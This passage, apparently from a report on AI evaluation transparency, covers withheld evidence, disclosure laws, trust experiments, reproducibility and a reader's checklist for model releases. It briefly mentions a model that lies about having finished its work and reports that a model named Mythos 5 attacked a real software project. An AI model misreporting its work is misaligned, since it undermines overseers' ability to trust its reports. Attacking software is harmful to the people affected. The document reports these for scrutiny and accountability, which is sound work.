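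Lack of skill mostly affects small teams. Hugging Face's own research found that users considered the sections on limitations and intended uses the hardest to write, which fits with how few limitations sections there are. Blank templates are harder to interpret, because someone who leaves the default text in place may not know what to write, may not care, or may never have expected anyone to download the model. Lack of skill is a poor excuse for leaving out settings, because anyone who can run a harness can upload its configuration file.

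### Questions, hazards and secrets

Contamination explains almost none of the counts above, though it is a good reason to keep some test questions private. Most of the results in the *Evaluation Cards* audit come from public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can already read, and publishing a temperature setting can't contaminate a test. A laboratory with a private test can still publish its settings, a few sample questions and a hash of the rest.

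A better reason to leave evidence out is that some details are hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues accepted this reason when they wrote the STREAM standard, and nobody seriously argues that companies should publish working answers to questions about weapons. But it applies to only a small part of a safety report. It doesn't explain Meta's single vague sentence on Llama 3.1, which Bowen and colleagues criticised. Meta could have said how many people took part, what they attempted and how much better they did with the model, without helping an attacker.

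Companies have also been fairly open about withholding evidence to protect trade secrets. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting METR's November assessment. An interviewee at a non-profit had trouble estimating a model's environmental impact because companies that rent out computing power wouldn't even disclose their data centres' zip codes.

Competitors can also train their own models on a strong model's full answers. Nous Research, for example, trained Hermes 4 partly on text from DeepSeek R1. A laboratory that publishes a million tokens of its best model's reasoning is therefore giving competitors useful training data. The laboratory could instead publish only the final answers and scores, and show the reasoning to an outside tester. This concern doesn't apply to a hobbyist who has already released the model's weights.

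Teams most often withhold details of their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of 16 notable open releases included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without it, outsiders can't check whether the data contained test questions, which makes the team's benchmark scores harder to trust. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. This shows that full disclosure is possible, but a public body has no commercial lead to protect, so it doesn't show that a company could do the same without hurting its business.

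Companies may also keep quiet about data for legal reasons. Reuel and colleagues suggest that some documentation standards never caught on because developers worried about revealing that they had used data unlawfully. This is the researchers' guess about the developers' motives.

### Bad results and the price of silence

The interviewees were more direct about embarrassment. One, who develops evaluations at a company, said the environment had become a touchy subject and companies didn't want to look bad, "so they just don't report anything." Another said their company considered bias to a reasonable extent but downplayed it in the current political climate. The same person said a company generally runs such tests if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

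Developers published more about energy use and emissions a few years ago than they do now, so they can't claim that nobody knows how to measure them. Embarrassment and trade secrecy may both have contributed to the decline, since larger training runs would make the numbers look worse and stronger competition would make companies more secretive about their computing.

Fear of bad publicity can also lead to more testing. Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, and an interviewee at a university thought this was because companies know that toxic output damages their reputation. A company has less reason to test for failures that nobody else would notice than for those likely to make headlines immediately, and if it doesn't run a test, it has no bad result to withhold.

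Teams would still rarely leave out evidence if doing so hurt them. But people choosing models, like many players in the laboratory disclosure game, don't seem suspicious enough when evidence is missing. In the 2022 snapshot of Hugging Face, 53 of the 100 most downloaded models had cards with no evaluation section. Those models might have been downloaded even more with one, but they were evidently popular without it.

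Large laboratories may be in a similar position. The Transparency Index places the big American developers it scored in the middle of its ranking. It suggests that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. If that is right, each company will publish about as much as its rivals, and they could all gradually publish less without any one of them standing out.

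### Automation and badges

The easiest way to get more documentation is to have software write it. Only 639 of the 32,111 cards in the 2022 snapshot had a section on environmental impact, and software had added about 85% of those sections, since the text of 542 matched what two automatic training tools insert. An evaluation harness could record evaluation settings in the same way, because it already has the temperature, length cap and version numbers in memory. One interviewee asked for automated tools and a good shared framework, while others wanted templates but warned that these had to be practical.

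Small rewards might help too. In January 2014, the journal *Psychological Science* began putting a badge on articles whose authors had made their data public. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell et al., 2016) found that the share of the journal's articles reporting open data rose from under 3% before the change to 39% in the first half of 2015, while data sharing stayed rare at comparison journals. Among articles that reported open data, those with a badge were also more likely to have data that was actually available, correct, usable and complete.

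The journal chose to introduce badges and changed other policies at about the same time, so the badges may not explain all of the improvement. Its authors may also have been unusually receptive, because psychology was in the middle of a public argument about results that nobody could repeat. A later randomised trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open* found that offering badges had no noticeable effect on data sharing. Medical researchers often have to protect patients' records, and a badge doesn't remove that obstacle.

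A Hugging Face badge for model cards that include logs and settings would probably work best for people who face only a small obstacle, such as a hobbyist who has the files but hasn't bothered to upload them. It would do little for a laboratory that is worried about a lawsuit. Someone would also have to check that the files exist and match the reported score, or cards with empty folders would soon get the badge.

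### What the law requires

Several laws now oblige large developers to write some of this down, though much of it goes to officials and not to the public.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What the public gets | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | A summary of the training content | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
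| EU code of practice | Companies that choose to sign | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce severe risks | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | $1 million per violation |
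| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | A safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Providers have to keep technical documentation for their models, though most open-source models are exempt. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk have to test them, including with adversarial attacks, and report serious incidents. Their documentation must include evaluation results and describe the methods. These providers have to show the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it.

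The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. A company that signs the safety chapter sends the AI Office a full report on each model with systemic risk. It publishes a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk, and can remove commercially sensitive information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

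These rules apply to almost no hobbyists. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. The Brie adapter took 36 minutes to train. Even a processor running at 10^15 operations a second would perform only about 2 × 10^18 operations in that time, less than one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

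California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. They must also say how far outside testers were involved. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what they removed and why. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. It does not require them to publish test questions, settings or logs, so a developer could comply fully without giving readers enough information to reproduce any of the results.

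The first prominent complaint under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, according to *Fortune*, a watchdog group called The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group could make this argument only because OpenAI had published both the framework and a system card to compare it with. A company might respond by writing a vaguer framework, and SB 53 does little to prevent that.

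New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 generally allows 15 days. The RAISE Act also creates an office to oversee developers.

The American fines are small for the companies that face them. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million, and the largest laboratories earn far more. The EU's maximum fine is at least 15 times as high as a share of revenue. A company found to have lied about safety could also lose customers, but a $1 million fine won't deter many false claims by itself.

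### When every team has to publish

When reports are compulsory, publishing one no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones, because both have to do it. Suppose again that 70% of releases have sound scores. If every team publishes the required report, a reader who sees one should still be 70% confident that the scores are sound. A missing report becomes more informative than before, because a company that breaks the law to avoid publishing probably has a reason to hide its results.

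The evidence that teams publish voluntarily can still help readers tell them apart. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 releases have sound scores, and that 60% of those come with logs, compared with 20% of the rest. Then 420 sound releases and 60 unsound ones have logs, so a reader who sees logs should be about 88% confident that the scores are sound. The quality of the required report may also separate teams, if careful developers find it easier to give exact settings, explain their thresholds and name the tests that went badly. But readers can compare only the reports they can see, and under the EU code the full versions go to the AI Office.

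## Whether linked evidence makes readers trust results, and whether it should

Publishing logs benefits a careful team only if readers notice them and trust its results more. That extra trust is justified only if results with logs are more reliable. But readers' trust can easily fail to match reliability. They may trust a false score more because it links to logs that nobody opens, or give a sound score no extra credit for the logs behind it.

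Psychologists have repeatedly tested whether people trust a study more when its authors share their data, but few researchers have run similar tests on AI systems. There is more evidence from AI on reliability, though some of it is about papers that predate today's language models.

### Badges and open data

Schneider, Rosman and colleagues (2022), in *Do Open Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists*, showed people the title pages of journal articles. Some pages had badges for open practices such as sharing data. Other pages showed that the authors had not earned the badges, and a third group had no badges, so readers couldn't tell what the authors had shared. Each person saw two of these versions.

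The journal version, *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* (2022), reports three experiments, with 270 student teachers, 250 social scientists and 257 members of the public. The badges affected trust as the researchers had expected, except that among the public they found no evidence that awarded badges raise trust above the level for pages without badges.

Seeing that authors had failed to earn a badge seems to be what swayed the public. This fits the disclosure game described earlier, in which many players weren't suspicious enough of others who disclosed nothing. People may hold missing evidence against someone only when they are told it is missing. If so, a notice reading "no evaluation logs" beside a score published without them might affect readers more than a badge on the pages of teams that publish their logs.

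In surveys, people say that openness matters to them. *Open science and public trust in science* (Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 504 people in Germany. According to ZBW's summary of the work, *Open Science and the trust of the public in science*, 74% said they trusted findings more when the researchers published the data. *Signaling the trustworthiness of science* describes a 2019 survey of 1,253 American adults, in which 68% said that open data and methods mattered when they decided whether to believe a finding. Only 7% of the people contacted for the American survey responded, and people in both surveys may have given the answer that sounded most sensible.

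Experiments avoid this problem by not asking directly. Rosman and colleagues had another 588 people read four made-up study summaries, some of which described open practices, and measured how much they trusted each one. The effects were positive overall but inconsistent, and a later review, *The societal impact of Open Science*, calls them inconclusive. In *Trusting on the Shoulders of Open Giants?*, Song, Markowitz and Taylor (2021) report clearer results. Across three experiments with 2,214 people in total, both academics and the public found research more credible when its summary described open practices.

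The effects may be weak partly because many people don't know what open data is for. ZBW concludes from the German experiment that openness can build trust if somebody explains it. A team in Austria tested this with a representative sample of 276 people. *Trust in (open) science* (2025), a SIPS conference abstract, reports that participants who first read a short introduction to open science did not show the expected boost in trust when they then read about studies that followed open science practices. A sample of that size could miss a small effect, and a longer introduction might work better.

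*No harm in being self-corrective* describes an earlier study in which people trusted psychology less after learning about proposed reforms, perhaps because they were surprised that researchers weren't already working that way. A laboratory that announces it will now publish its evaluation settings could get the same reaction.

The most recent experiment, reported in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026), compares openness with older signs of quality. Participants imagined that they were jurors and read summaries of memory research relevant to each case. Some summaries said that the researchers had preregistered the study, meaning that they had publicly recorded their plan in advance. This is close to what a team does when it publishes a hash of its test questions before training. All participants had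 read a glossary and passed a quiz on it, so they knew what preregistration meant.

Among people without doctorates, average confidence in the finding was 60.45 out of 100 with preregistration and 60.44 without any mention of it. Sample size had a much larger effect, raising confidence from 53 for studies with about 10 participants to 68 for studies with about 1,000. People with doctorates responded even more strongly to sample size, and there was no clear evidence that preregistration affected them either. They trusted replications about five points more than original studies, while other participants made no such distinction. If this holds for AI, having an outside tester reproduce a score will increase researchers' trust more than customers' trust.

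None of these details affected how guilty the participants thought the suspect was. The cases were fictional, and jurors in a real trial would hear arguments about the research. Still, readers may rate a well-documented result more highly and make the same decision anyway.

These findings apply only loosely to AI. A model announcement comes from someone who wants people to use the model, while most of these participants were reading about academic research. Rosman and colleagues did test whether open practices make up for any trust that research loses by being privately funded, and found no evidence that they do. The readers also differ, because someone choosing a model to download is often a developer and probably has more in common with the social scientists in the badge experiments than with the public.

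### Links, labels and warnings in AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows people the same benchmark score with and without a link to its code or logs. The closest experiment tested links in chatbot answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some got answers without links, and others got one or five. For some of those who got links, the researchers replaced the real ones with links from other people's questions.

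People trusted answers more when they came with links, even random ones, though relevant links raised trust more. Five links raised trust no more than one did. These effects may be less certain than they look, because the comparison of link numbers treats about 3,000 ratings as independent when each person gave ten of them.

Participants checked the links on 193 of the 1,976 answers with links, or about 10%. A "check" meant hovering the mouse over a link, which showed the web address, so even this figure exaggerates how much they read. When people checked an answer with random links, they rated it 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no links. The advantage of having a link had disappeared, possibly because they saw that the address was irrelevant, or because the people who checked were more sceptical from the start.

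A similar experiment on model releases should include false scores as well as true ones. If a link to the logs raised trust in both equally, readers would be more confident but no better at telling true scores from false ones.

A certification label is simpler than a link because it reduces an audit to a mark that readers can understand at a glance. In three studies, *Beyond Black Boxes* found that a simple label increased people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. But Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, cite an experiment that found no evidence of increased trust. The researchers who ran it suggested that labels work best for systems that people already consider moderately trustworthy.

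Fischer and colleagues also interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about labels showing a model's accuracy and energy use. One compared them to the labels on washing machines and called them "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". How much the interviewees trusted a label depended heavily on who had issued it, but they disagreed about whether companies should be able to certify themselves.

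Labels may also make people less careful. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier research in which certification raised trust before people had used a system and reduced their vigilance. But in the paper's own experiment with 500 people, detailed warnings about the risks of using language models for health questions lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations compared with a standard disclaimer. The warnings did not make people more confident about when to rely on the models, except among those who already knew more about AI.

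A frank system card might work the same way. A customer who reads that a model sometimes lies about having finished its work may trust the model less but still not know which of its reports to check. The card would be more useful if it also showed how often this happened and on which tasks.

### Forty-two new model cards

Only one experiment measured what happens when real models get better documentation. In Liang and colleagues' study of Hugging Face, one of the researchers wrote detailed cards, averaging about 600 words, for 42 fairly popular models that previously had no card or one of at most 100 words. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

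| | Change in weekly downloads | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, 26 models | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| First batch's control group | +2.4% | +0.5% to +4.4% |
| Second batch, 16 models | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |

Downloads in the second batch's control group didn't change significantly, so the cards seem to have had a large effect in one week and none in the other. Across all 42 models, the average increase was about 12%, and most of it came from the second batch.

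Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving hid an effect in the first batch. That doesn't explain the difference between the batches very well, because the holiday fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads. Chance may explain it better, since in a group of 16, a single model whose downloads quadrupled would raise the average by 19 percentage points.

Even if the second result is right, trust may not explain it. A detailed card can attract users who never look at the test scores by telling them what the model does and how to run it. The experiment also changed everything on the card at once. To isolate the effect of evaluation evidence, researchers would have to give half the models a complete card and the other half the same card plus logs and settings.

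### Whether results with files are more reliable

A linked file is evidence that a result is sound only to the extent that sound results have one more often than unsound results do, as in the earlier Bayesian example. Nobody has measured this for model releases. The best comparison from AI research is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, in which Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight because they couldn't get the data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22.

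They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared code and data (86%), but only five of the fifteen that shared data alone (33%). If sharing code made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

This doesn't show that the papers with code were right more often. Without the code, the researchers had to rebuild each method from its description, and they list running out of time as a cause in seven of the ten cases where they failed. They also cite an earlier project that rebuilt the methods of 255 papers and reproduced 63.5% of them, nearly twice the 33% they found. Code makes a result easier to check, but it is much less clear whether authors who share code also make fewer mistakes.

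Papers with poorly documented or partly missing code were no harder to reproduce, as long as the authors had shared some code. Badly described data was a much bigger problem, for example when the version online didn't match the one in the paper. A team with only an hour to spare should therefore upload its script as it is and spend the hour identifying exactly which test questions it used.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) applies the 86% and 33% rates to AI papers published from 2014 to 2024 and estimates that the reproducible share rose from 28% to 64%. Researchers certainly share more than they used to, but nobody re-ran the later papers for this estimate. The 86% rate comes from six successes in seven attempts, so the true rate for papers with code could be anywhere from about 42% to almost 100%.

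An open-data badge is weak evidence that other people can reproduce an article's results. In April 2019, *Psychological Science* published its first issue in which every research article had one. In *What's in a Badge?* (2023), Crüwell, Apthorp and ten colleagues tried to reproduce the results of all 14 articles, with at least three people working on each. Every article came with at least some data, and six came with analysis code. The team rated one article exactly reproducible and three essentially reproducible, with small deviations, while the other ten met neither standard.

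Badges at this journal led to more sharing and more usable data, but a reader who took a badge to mean that others could reproduce the results would have been wrong for ten of the 14 articles. Those ten aren't necessarily wrong. Eight of the 14 had no code, so Crüwell and colleagues had to work out how the authors had analysed the data. Since every article had a badge, the study can't show whether articles with badges are more reproducible than those without. The team suggests that journals check reproducibility during peer review instead of awarding badges for disclosure. A model-hosting site could do something similar by running a small part of each published evaluation before displaying a badge.

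### Five hundred sentiment models

On Hugging Face, documentation is a much better guide to a model's popularity than to its quality. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) examined the 500 most downloaded models for labelling a text's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral. Four people checked 39 items on every model card, and the researchers tested the models on tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news.

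Model card completeness had a correlation of 0.62 with download rank, but only 0.02 to 0.23 with test performance, depending on the dataset and the difficulty of the examples. Even at 0.23, completeness accounts for only about 5% of the variation in performance rank. Good cards could lead to more downloads, but popularity could also lead to better cards, since the owner of a popular model has more reason to write a good one.

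Popularity wasn't a reliable guide to quality either. Its correlation with performance was at most 0.27, and after the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same data, it was slightly negative on most of the tests. The comparison is a little unfair to some models. The paper's main example of a popular model that did badly ranked 12th for downloads and 266th on easy tweets. The tweets were in English and the model is German, as its name shows, so people who downloaded it for German text may have chosen well.

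Kadasi and colleagues claim that about 88% of authors overstated their model's performance. About 60% of the models had no reported score, so this figure applies to at most 200 models. Almost none of the model cards specified the test data, so the researchers used public datasets from similar fields and counted a score as overstated if the model did worse on them. But a model that scores 0.90 on hotel reviews may well score 0.75 on tweets, so a lower score on a different dataset doesn't show that the author exaggerated.

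The 88% is therefore poor evidence of dishonesty, but it is a good reason for people choosing a model to expect a lower score on their own text than the one on the card. The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 new Reddit comments, mostly from political discussions. The average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.41, compared with 0.74 on the cards. The people who labelled the comments often disagreed with each other, which probably lowered the scores somewhat. If the cards had listed their test data, anyone could have checked how much of the gap came from the change of text and how much from exaggeration.

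In *Making Your Weights Great*, the small developer Remyx AI describes how little its documentation seemed to matter. It released a model with a detailed card and better results than its earlier one, and the announcement attracted a lot of attention. The older model, which already had about 1,000 downloads a month, then received more than 30,000 over a weekend, although its page pointed to the new version. This is one company's experience, and downloads also rose after it posted an unrelated meme, but it fits the correlations above. People may be relying on download counts instead of reading the card.

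### How trust gets ahead of the evidence

If people trust a score more because it has a link next to it, a dishonest team can link to an empty folder, the base model's results or thousands of lines of logs from a different test. As long as few readers open the link, the team gains as much trust as one that published the right files. The Austrian researchers raised the same concern, that people could use open-science cues to make misinformation look more trustworthy.

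Length can have a similar effect. At two minutes a page, Anthropic's 319-page card from June would take more than ten hours to read, so most people with an opinion of it must be relying on a summary, a few sections or its size. No experiment seems to have tested whether people trust longer safety reports more. In the chatbot study, five links were no more persuasive than one. But length is a poor measure of how well a report covers a subject, as Anthropic's low average for social-impact reporting showed.

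Good evidence for one claim can also make readers less critical of other claims in the same document. For example, a team might publish complete logs for a maths test and then write that the model is safe for children.

### Trusting a result and trusting a company

Anthropic ranked first in the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. That November, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. They objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that in February it had dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The signatories included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index.

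The ranking and the statement are compatible, since the best company in a group can still be unsafe. Neither shows whether a particular number in an Anthropic report is right. Someone who signed the statement can accept Anthropic's account of how Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, and may cite it as a reason for signing. Even readers who admire the company should ask how many attempts a model had at each question.

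Readers need the settings, the logs and preferably a second measurement to judge a result. If the benchmark is public and the logs are published, it hardly needs to matter who ran the test. But readers can't inspect private evidence, such as the dangerous biology questions behind a safety claim, so they have to rely partly on their opinion of the company, along with whatever an outside tester reports. To form that opinion, they need to know whether the company keeps its commitments and what it does when a test goes badly.

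### Ten minutes with a model release

A reader with ten minutes should start with the checks that are quickest and most likely to rule a claim out.

1. **Match the version (one minute).** Find the exact name or revision of the model that the team tested, and compare it with the one on offer. If they differ, as with Llama 4 Maverick, the score belongs to another model.
2. **Find the number of questions and attempts (one minute).** Dividing 100 by the square root of the number of questions gives a rough margin of error in percentage points. For 100 questions it is 10 points, so a three-point lead over a rival means very little.
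3. **See who ran the test (one minute).** If it was an outside tester, look for a note on whether the developer could edit or block the report.
4. **Open the link (two minutes).** Check that the files exist and that they cover this test and this model. A base model's safety report or an unfilled template doesn't count.
5. **Read five outputs (three minutes).** Include at least one that the scorer marked wrong, and for an agent, look at where it found its answer. Five random outputs have an 83% chance of including a problem that affects 30% of them, but only a 23% chance for one that affects 5%.
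6. **Search for other results (two minutes).** Look for an independent score, a complaint in the model's discussion page or a dated correction from the developer.

Safety claims about closed models rarely come with files that readers can open. When there are no files, the five minutes for steps 4 and 5 are better spent checking the report for whether the safeguards were on during testing, what result would have stopped the release, and what the developer says it left out.
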